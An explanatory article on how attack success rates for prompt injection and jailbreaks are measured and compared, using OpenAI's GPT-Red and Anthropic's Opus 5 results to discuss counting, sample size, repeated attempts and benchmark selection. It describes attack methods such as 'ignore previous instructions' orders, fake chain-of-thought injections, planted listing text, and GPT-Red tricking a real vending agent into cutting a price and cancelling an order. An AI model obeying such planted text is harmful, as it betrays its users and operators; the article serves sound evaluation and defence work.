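# What relative reductions in attack success on in-house benchmarks say about real security

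## What a reported drop in attack success measures

The attack success rate of an AI model is the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, often report progress in security by comparing an older model's rate with its successor's. For example, in *GPT-Red*, a post of July 15, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had "6x fewer failures on our hardest direct prompt injection benchmark" than the company's best production model of four months earlier. The post doesn't name the older model or give either failure rate.

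OpenAI compared how often direct prompt injections succeeded on a benchmark, so the sixfold drop it reported does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is six times safer to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported six times fewer failures on direct prompt injections without mentioning the benchmark, and SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise reported that these failures had fallen to a sixth. IT Brief UK mentioned the benchmark but changed "failures" to "vulnerabilities", which suggests a count of flaws in the model rather than a rate of successful attacks.

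### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. A model in use takes instructions from its maker, the business that built a product on it, the person typing, and sometimes the web pages or files it reads. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of trust among these parties, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. A prompt injection succeeds when text from a less trusted party overrides instructions from a more trusted one.

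In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, gives harmless examples in which a high-priority message tells the model to keep a PIN secret or never to write the word "applesauce". The attack works if a lower-priority message gets the model to reveal the PIN or write the word. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the text sits in content that the model reads while working for them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI to research apartments. A landlord has planted text in a listing, and the AI recommends that apartment regardless of the user's preferences.

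A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. For example, a model that refuses to write a fake news story may write it when the user presents the request as role-play. Jailbreaks and direct injections both come from the user, but progress against one does not necessarily bring progress against the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, reports that Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

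### How a test produces a rate

Every test of this kind needs a set of scenarios, attacks, a target, a number of attempts and a judge. A scenario specifies the model's task, what the attacker can control and what the attacker wants. In OpenAI's direct injection tests, the attacker writes a single message, while in the indirect ones the attacker might control the body of one email or a region of one web page. For jailbreaks, a scenario can be as simple as a forbidden request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 such requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm.

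The attacks come either from an existing set or from a generator. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve known techniques and kept the exact list secret, partly so that developers could not train against it. GPT-Red is a generator, a language model that OpenAI trained to write attacks, try them on the target and revise them.

A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks written before the defence under test existed, or without regard to it. Such a benchmark can't show further progress once a model resists every attack in it, as GPT-5.5 did on OpenAI's set of known injections against connectors (links to services such as email). GPT-5.1 had resisted 64.9% of them. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. A transferred attack is developed against one model and then tried on another, and it can fail simply because it was developed against a different model. When Wallace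 and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, the attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight.

The target of an attack may be the model alone or the model with its safeguards, which are protections outside the model such as classifiers that inspect inputs or block actions. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks without the full set of safeguards it uses in production. Wallace and colleagues write that one of their indirect injection tests overstates what real attackers would achieve, because it also leaves out such protections. Attack success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 let through none of 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate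 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Repeated attempts can also be counted in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and gets 30 successes spread over 12 scenarios, the attempt-level rate is 3% (30 of 1,000) and the scenario-level rate is 12% (12 of 100). Published work calls both the "attack success rate". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term sounds like a fraction of attacks but in jailbreak studies is a fraction of the attacker's goals. Wallace and colleagues use it in both senses within one paper. Their results for GPT-5.6 under attack by GPT-Red are averages over attempts.

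The last component is the judge, the person or program that sorts responses into successes and failures. A short program can check whether a response reveals a secret PIN, but even simple checks like this can be wrong. In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, the rules forbade emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check would have counted that reply as a breach. OpenAI later revised the grading in these environments to remove such ambiguities.

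Jailbreaks are much harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges from this literature on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. A human annotator counted successful attacks in 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Under one judge, Llama-2's rate was more than twice Llama-3's, and under another it was less than half.

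Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even wider gap. Attacks that translate a request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when the answer also had to be specific and convincing. They read 50 of one model's responses to these attacks, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Both groups tested small open models, and one person provided all the human labels in Wan and colleagues' work, so the gaps may differ in size on the latest commercial systems. Results on those systems still depend on the judge, and this affects jailbreak figures more than tests with a PIN.

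### Relative and absolute reduction

Statisticians usually define a relative reduction as the old failure rate minus the new one, divided by the old one. OpenAI instead gave the old rate divided by the new one. Its "six times fewer failures" means that the new rate is a sixth of the old, which is a relative reduction of five sixths, or about 83%. The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points. A fall from 6% to 1% and a fall from 0.06% to 0.01% are both sixfold, but the absolute reduction is 5 points in the first case and 0.05 points in the second.

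Developers sometimes publish both rates. In the system card, OpenAI estimated that responses with forbidden sexual content would be 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, which it considered low. Elsewhere in the card, it gave only a ratio, saying that its new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Maple and colleagues report a difference of 7.57 percentage points, with unsafe responses across the eight systems they tested rising from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

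OpenAI did not give the starting rate for its sixfold claim, and readers can't work it out with certainty from the post. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Six times that is 0.3%, but this is the older model's rate only if both figures come from the same test, which OpenAI did not confirm.

Judge errors affect the absolute and relative reductions differently. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rate is, on average, the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it counts as successes. If a judge catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, true success rates of 6% and 1% will be measured as about 6.9% and 2.0%. The absolute reduction is still about 5 points, but the ratio between the rates falls from 6 to about 3.5. If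 the judge errs more often on one model's outputs than on the other's, the ratio can rise or fall.

### Who chooses the test

In an in-house benchmark, the developer of the model being tested chooses the attacks, scenarios or scoring. Examples include OpenAI's "hardest direct prompt injection benchmark" and the agentic safety suite on which Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed as well as or better than Claude Opus 4.8, with the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. In-house tests are useful because the developer can run them on every version of a model before release and make them harder once they no longer reveal faults.

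A developer can also arrange for an outside group to test its system by attacking it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, probed OpenAI's prototypes for jailbreaks, then tried again after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. Shared benchmarks, such as the one from the industry consortium MLCommons, apply the same procedure to many developers' models. In a public competition, anyone who signs up can attack, and the organisers collect the attacks that work.

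Real tests mix these types. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection and ran GPT-Red on them. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Although the scenarios came from a public competition, the result counts as in-house because OpenAI supplied the attacker and ran the test.

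### Three claims from one ratio

At its narrowest, a sixfold reduction can support the claim that the new model resists these attacks better than the old one did. That claim holds only if both models faced the same scenarios, number of attempts and attacker effort, the judge was about as accurate on both, and the difference is too large to be luck. A generator such as GPT-Red can write different prompts for each model, so the claim then covers whatever attacks it generates, not a fixed set of prompts.

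A broader claim is that the new model resists attacks better in general. OpenAI made both claims in one sentence, calling GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model to prompt injections to date and offering the benchmark result as evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of inference to one from a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one, that result describes the patients in the trial. To call the treatment superior, a doctor must also assume that those patients resemble patients outside the trial, and that three-year survival is the right measure once side effects and cost are considered. For a model, the corresponding assumptions are that the test attacks resemble real ones, including those that people will devise after studying the new model, and that the judge's criterion for success matches the harm that matters.

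Most readers want to know whether people who use the new model will suffer fewer successful attacks. That depends on the type of attack, how many attacks people face, which safeguards surround the model, what the model has permission to do, and whether attackers and users behave as they did before. OpenAI's sentence concerns direct injections, where the user is the attacker, but users are more exposed to indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of indirect injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. It added that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

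One can accept that models have become harder to attack without concluding that their users are safe. The programmer Simon Willison described a challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. He took this as a sign that the developers' training is working, but still advised against deploying a system in which a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

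## How the ratio depends on counting, sample size and repeated attempts

Over 1,000 attacks, a sixfold reduction in attack success from 60% to 10% prevents 500 successes and leaves 100, while a sixfold reduction from 0.6% to 0.1% prevents 5 and leaves 1. Someone deciding whether a defence is worth deploying needs the difference between the two rates, because multiplying it by the number of attacks gives the number of successes prevented.

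The ratio is more useful than the difference for judging an attacker's effort. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. A fall from 0.6% to 0.1% raises that average from about 167 to 1,000, and a fall from 60% to 10% raises it from fewer than 2 to 10, so the attacker needs six times as many attempts in both cases. A ratio can also carry over to new settings better than a difference. A filter that stops five of every six attacks cuts successes sixfold whatever the starting rate, provided it works equally well on the attacks in each setting.

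The size of the ratio also depends on which outcome the developer counts. When attack success falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, successful attacks become six times rarer, while the share of attacks that the model resists rises from 99.4% to 99.9%, a relative improvement of half a percent. Both descriptions are correct, but the sixfold reduction sounds far more impressive.

### Counting attempts or scenarios

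Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. In its coding test, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts at indirect prompt injection in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

With thinking enabled and no safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, about a 12.6-fold reduction. But the attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios at least once on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5, about a 1.8-fold reduction. The table gives the results without safeguards for all three of Anthropic's tests, with ratios calculated from the published figures.

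| Test | Thinking | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Ratio | Broken scenarios, Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | With | 7.03% → 0.56% | 12.6 | 23 → 13 | 1.8 |
| | Without | 17.44% → 0.41% | 42.5 | 38 → 8 | 4.8 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | With | 7.14% → 0.54% | 13.2 | 7 → 1 | 7.0 |
| | Without | 6.21% → 0.39% | 15.9 | 9 → 1 | 9.0 |
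| Browser use (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | With | 31.5% → 3.70% | 8.5 | 81 → 11 | 7.4 |
| | Without | 17.8% → 4.30% | 4.1 | 60 → 15 | 4.0 |

The smallest and largest ratios in the table, 1.8 and 42.5, both come from the coding test. Anthropic could have accurately advertised either one.

The two counts give different ratios when the new model fails less often within the scenarios that an attacker can still break. In the coding test with thinking, the attacker had about 562 successes against Opus 4.8, or 24 per broken scenario. Against Opus 5 it had about 45, or between 3 and 4 per broken scenario. Most of the improvement therefore came from the attacker succeeding less often in scenarios it could still break. In the browser test, the attacker succeeded in about five out of ten attempts per broken scenario on Opus 4.8 and about four out of ten on Opus 5. The improvement there came mainly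 from fewer breakable scenarios, so the two ratios are close.

The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. If an attacker plants one piece of text on a public web page for many agents to read, it will work on roughly the share of agents given by the attempt-level rate. The scenario-level rate matters when an attacker can keep trying against one company's agent until something works.

Developers also differ in what they leave out of the count. In an earlier browser test, on models up to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic calculated the rate using only the attacks each model encountered, so an attack on a page the model never opened did not count as a failed attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic reported harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each prompt.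 If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

### Repeated attempts against one target

The scenario-level rate rises with the number of attempts, and the ratio between two models' rates changes too. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

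The table applies this formula to a fall in p from 0.6% to 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of a breach at p = 0.6% | Chance of a breach at p = 0.1% | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 6.0 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 5.9 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 45.2% | 9.5% | 4.7 | 35.7 points |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 36.5 points |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0 | 0.0 points |

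An attacker with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to break the older model and still has a 63% chance of breaking the newer one. The sixfold improvement remains in the number of attempts needed for an even chance of a breach, which rises from about 115 to 693. Whether this increase protects anyone depends on what each attempt costs and on whether the defender notices failed attempts and cuts the attacker off.

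Anthropic's coding results don't fit the assumption that attempts are independent. If every attempt against Opus 4.8 had a 7.03% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break practically all 40 scenarios. At 0.56% per attempt, they would break about 27 on Opus 5. The attacker broke 23 on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5. Chance can't explain the gap, since the Opus 5 count would normally stay within about six of 27. The computer-use figures that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 don't fit either. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would practically always succeed, but the reported rate was 78.6%.

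### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In a hypothetical test of 40 scenarios, 20 are impossible to break and attacks on the other 20 succeed 14% of the time. The average success rate is 7%, but 200 attempts on each scenario will break only 20 of them. Further successes in a scenario that is already broken raise the attempt-level rate without adding to the scenario count, so putting the average rate into the formula always overestimates the number of broken scenarios when their difficulty varies.

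An attacker gains little from attempts that resemble ones that have already failed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different, and recommends reporting how many distinct responses they produced.

Statisticians often describe unequal difficulty with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Each scenario gets its own success probability, drawn from a curve with two parameters, α and β, and its attempts are then independent. The average success probability is α/(α + β). When α is small, many scenarios have probabilities close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the share of scenarios that survive N attempts, which can be written as a product:

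β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a scenario that has survived so far also survives the next attempt. After j failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This probability shrinks as j grows because a scenario that has survived many attempts is probably a hard one. For large N, the surviving share is roughly proportional to 1/N^α, so if α is 0.2, an attacker needs about 32 times as many attempts to halve that share.

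For the coding test with thinking, the values that reproduce both of Anthropic's counts are about α = 0.19 and β = 2.5 for Opus 4.8, and α = 0.21 and β = 38 for Opus 5. With these values, ten attempts per scenario would break about 11 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 2 on Opus 5, a ratio of 5.7. A thousand attempts would break about 27 and 20, a ratio of 1.4. On the 200th attempt, a still unbroken scenario has about a 0.09% chance of breaking on either model. Opus 5's advantage would then lie almost entirely in the scenarios that are easier to break.

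These projections are only an illustration. The beta distribution has two parameters, so it can match two published numbers exactly even if it is the wrong model, and the close fit is no evidence for it. Results for each scenario would allow a real test.

The simple formula still works for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of many targets. If the targets resemble Anthropic's coding scenarios, where the average success rate is 0.56% per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 of them once each has a 67% chance of at least one success. When the attacker made 200 attempts on a single scenario, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 cases, or 33%.

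### How success grows over thousands of attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly altered versions of the same forbidden request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was asked once, unaltered. After 100 altered versions of each request, at least one version had succeeded for 41% of the requests, and after 10,000, for 78%. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Using results from the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast success rates at up to 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

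A power law is surprising here because, if attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail drops exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request did follow the exponential curve. The average over all requests fell more slowly because a few requests had an extremely low probability of success on each attempt and kept failing for many attempts. The paper proves that a power law appears only if the distribution of these probabilities has a particular shape near zero. An older Llama model had no such group of very hard requests, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

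Feng and colleagues used the beta distribution to predict success after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts on each request. They tested three attack methods on two models, with two automated judges. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that puts each request's measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the beta method predicted 89.4% while the simpler method predicted 77.2%. The simpler method's predictions were too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a measured rate of zero, so the formula predicts no successes however many more attempts are made. Using one average rate for every request instead predicts too many successes.

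The beta distribution may be wrong for very large numbers of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the power-law exponent drifts as attempts increase. The paper proposes a log-normal distribution of difficulty, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution. If this is right, a forecast based on a fixed power law will eventually overestimate how many requests remain safe. The experiments used open models with up to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those leading developers sell.

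Repeated attempts can also change which of two models looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% for a single answer to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. The ratio between these two models grew from 1.6 to 2.7, so more attempts don't always bring the ratio closer to 1. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 samples. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attack methods, where the one that was weaker on the first attempt overtook the other by the fifteenth.

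Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 0.1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false alarm in 63% of scenarios even if the model never fails. Hughes and colleagues reviewed all flagged answers by hand for this reason. A program that checks whether an attacker's planted action took place is less prone to this problem.

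Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for ways to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a given harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to predict the highest probability among many more requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that the later requests came from the same source as the test requests, and note that real attackers may adapt.

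Other methods deliberately make failures more common, then correct for this mathematically. Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model they had made less safe, and could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 with up to roughly 1,000 labelled outputs. Both methods need access to a model's inner workings or output probabilities, so they suit developers better than outside testers. They reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare failures for a given source of requests, but they don't show whether attackers will use that source.

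### Small counts and clustered attempts

Even when two models face the same number of attempts, a ratio between small counts is very uncertain. Suppose an attacker succeeds 6 times against the old model and once against the new one, out of thousands of independent attempts on each. The measured reduction is sixfold, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 276. The new model might be slightly worse or much better. With 60 and 10 successes, the interval is about 3 to 13, and with 600 and 100 it is about 5 to 7. Precision depends mostly on the smaller count, which shrinks as models improve.

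Many evaluations use the central limit theorem to calculate error bars, which means assuming that an average follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against doing this with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact methods based on the binomial distribution, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval, also work for small counts.

Comparing two low rates takes a large test. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. If OpenAI's claimed sixfold drop and its 0.05% failure rate came from the same test, the rate fell from 0.3% to 0.05%. The same formula gives about 3,450 prompts per model for detecting that fall.

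Anthropic's coding test had 8,000 attempts per model, in clusters of 200 that shared a scenario. If one attempt succeeds in a scenario, others are more likely to succeed there too, so each further attempt adds less information than an attempt in a new scenario would. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which Kaur gives as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, or how alike results in the same cluster are. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

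Clustering makes the 12.6-fold reduction much less certain. The beta distributions fitted to Anthropic's results imply a correlation between attempts at the same scenario of about 0.27 for Opus 4.8 and 0.03 for Opus 5. The 8,000 attempts then carry as much information as about 145 independent ones for the older model and 1,300 for the newer one. Treating every attempt as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 17 for the ratio, and allowing for clustering widens it to roughly 5 to 32. A claim about other scenarios like these needs the wider interval, but the narrower one is roughly right for a claim about these 40 alone. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work in which allowing for clustering made error bars more than three times as wide as those usually reported.

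The scenario-level ratio is uncertain too. The drop from 23 broken scenarios to 13 gives an interval of about 1.05 to 3 for the ratio, if we treat the two models' results as independent. Both models faced the same scenarios, so a scenario-by-scenario comparison could be more precise, but Anthropic published only totals. Also in its coding results, the number of broken scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic added probes, a safeguard that inspects what the model reads, while the attempt-level rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The rise in broken scenarios is more likely to be chance than a sign that the safeguard helped the attacker.

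The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios. With thinking and without safeguards, Opus 5 failed roughly 15 times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. Without that scenario, its attack success rate would have been zero, and with a second one like it, the rate would have nearly doubled. Opus 4.8 failed in seven scenarios. The 95% interval for the share of such scenarios that this attacker could break is 0.2% to 34% for Opus 5 and 23% to 77% for Opus 4.8.

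Opus 5 is probably more robust in this setting, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the scenario that broke Opus 5 also broke Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did not publish. If it did, six scenarios changed, all for the better, and two equally robust models would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If it did not, seven scenarios improved and one got worse, and equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Anthropic dismisses a smaller difference in this test, from 0.39% to 0.43%, as noise because it comes from a single additional success.

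### What zero successes can show

In the browser test with auto mode, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the result as a possible breakthrough but limited the claim of near-immunity to Anthropic's own software.

The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a success is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a success needed to bound the rate: 29 for below 10%, 299 for below 1%, and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

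For 129 scenarios, the upper bound is about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with this attacker breaking up to about one in 43 scenarios of the same kind within ten attempts. If the true share of breakable scenarios were 1%, there would still be a 27% chance of seeing none broken in a test of this size.

Ten attempts in the same scenario are not ten independent trials, so using all 1,290 attempts as the number of trials would wrongly give a bound of 0.23%, ten times lower. The 129 clean scenarios with thinking can't be added to the 129 without it either, because they are the same scenarios. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of developers' reports, warns against treating counts of tasks and attempts as independent trials. It also notes that a reported 0% need not mean zero successes if the developer doesn't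 state the number of trials or how it rounded.

The zero is also weak evidence of progress from one model to the next. With auto mode, Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios, and dividing its failure rate by Opus 5's zero gives no finite ratio. The upper bound for Opus 5, 2.3%, is higher than the 0.8% measured for Opus 4.8, so the data don't rule out that the newer model is slightly worse in this configuration. Claude Mythos 5 also had no failures with auto mode, although attackers broke 71 scenarios without it, so Opus 5's zero is mostly due to the safeguards.

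The bound covers only scenarios that resemble the 129 in the test. Anthropic chose these to ensure that the model would see the attacks, rather than sampling at random from the pages people visit. Kaur shows that without an assumption that links test scenarios to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. A weakness could be very rare among test scenarios but common among real pages, or among pages that attackers write after studying the product.

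The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who makes more than ten attempts or uses better methods, and it doesn't measure how many attacks people encounter. It applies only with auto mode switched on. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios with thinking and 15 without thinking. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses probes, but Anthropic didn't include a setting with probes alone in this test.

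## How the choice of attacks shapes the result

Suppose a tester has 10,000 candidate attacks, of which 500 succeed against only model A, 500 against only model B and 500 against both. Each model fails on 1,000 attacks, or 10%, so the two are equally weak. If the tester builds a benchmark from A's 1,000 failures, A fails on all of them and B on only 500, which makes B look twice as robust. The result reverses if the benchmark is built from B's failures.

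| Attacks in the benchmark | Number | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Those that beat A | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Those that beat B | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Those that beat A, B or both | 1,500 | 67% | 67% |

A benchmark built from A's failures leaves out the attacks that beat only B, so B's score depends only on how many of the attacks that beat A also beat B. Suppose A fails on 1,000 candidate attacks, and B fails on 500 of those plus 500 others. The two fail equally often on the full set of candidates, but the benchmark shows B failing half as often as A. If B failed on 1,500 others instead of 500, it would fail on 2,000 candidates, twice as many as A, and the benchmark would still show it failing half as often.

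Developers often collect attacks that beat a model they already have and then run them on its successor. Because they chose the attacks for beating the old model, the comparison favours the new one.

Luck can add to this effect, since the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of working on any model. About 100 will work on the old model, and the tester keeps those. On a fresh run, about 10 of those 100 will work on either model. A tester who compares the new model's 10 failures with the old model's original 100 will report a tenfold reduction even though the new model is no more secure. Running the attacks again on the old model corrects this error, but the test still omits attacks that work only on the new model.

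Real attacks that succeed once can fail when repeated. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed the second time. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where reruns did comparatively well, the success rate was only somewhere above 50%.

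### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The problem of selection is more complicated with GPT-Red, because OpenAI used it both to train and to test GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing with each other. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Each round starts with a scenario, a defender, an attack goal such as leaking private data, and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft until it submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets a reward if the final attack achieves its goal. The defender gets one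 if it resists the attack and still completes the user's task.

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. A varied group made it search for each defender's particular weaknesses.

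Early in training, the attacker wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. It later found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which planted text imitates a model's private reasoning and the model treats that text as its own reasoning.

GPT-Red, the trained attacker, had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people who had attacked the same scenarios. Changing the attacker therefore changed a single model's failure rate more than sixfold, a difference as large as the improvement OpenAI claimed between models.

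Some of that gap may come from differences in conditions. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only in the second of its two main waves, so people had less time to study it. In most scenarios the human attackers also had to keep the user from noticing the attack. If OpenAI's copy of the scenarios didn't enforce this rule, GPT-Red had an easier task. Access to the target also mattered, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without it and much better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

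GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a simulation. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

### Testing GPT-5.6 against the attacker that trained it

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, then measured how often GPT-Red could break the finished model. Earlier versions of the attacker had already supplied attacks for several previous models.

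OpenAI defines the resulting rate in its system card as successful attacks divided by queries to the model. The 0.05% failure rate on direct injections therefore means about one success per 2,000 queries, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% rate on indirect injections means about one in 27. TechRepublic reported slightly lower indirect injection rates for the two cheaper models in the family, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

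These rates favour GPT-5.6 in a comparison with older models. GPT-Red earned rewards for breaking models up to GPT-5.5, so it had learned to exploit their weaknesses. It had never trained against GPT-5.6, which had been trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

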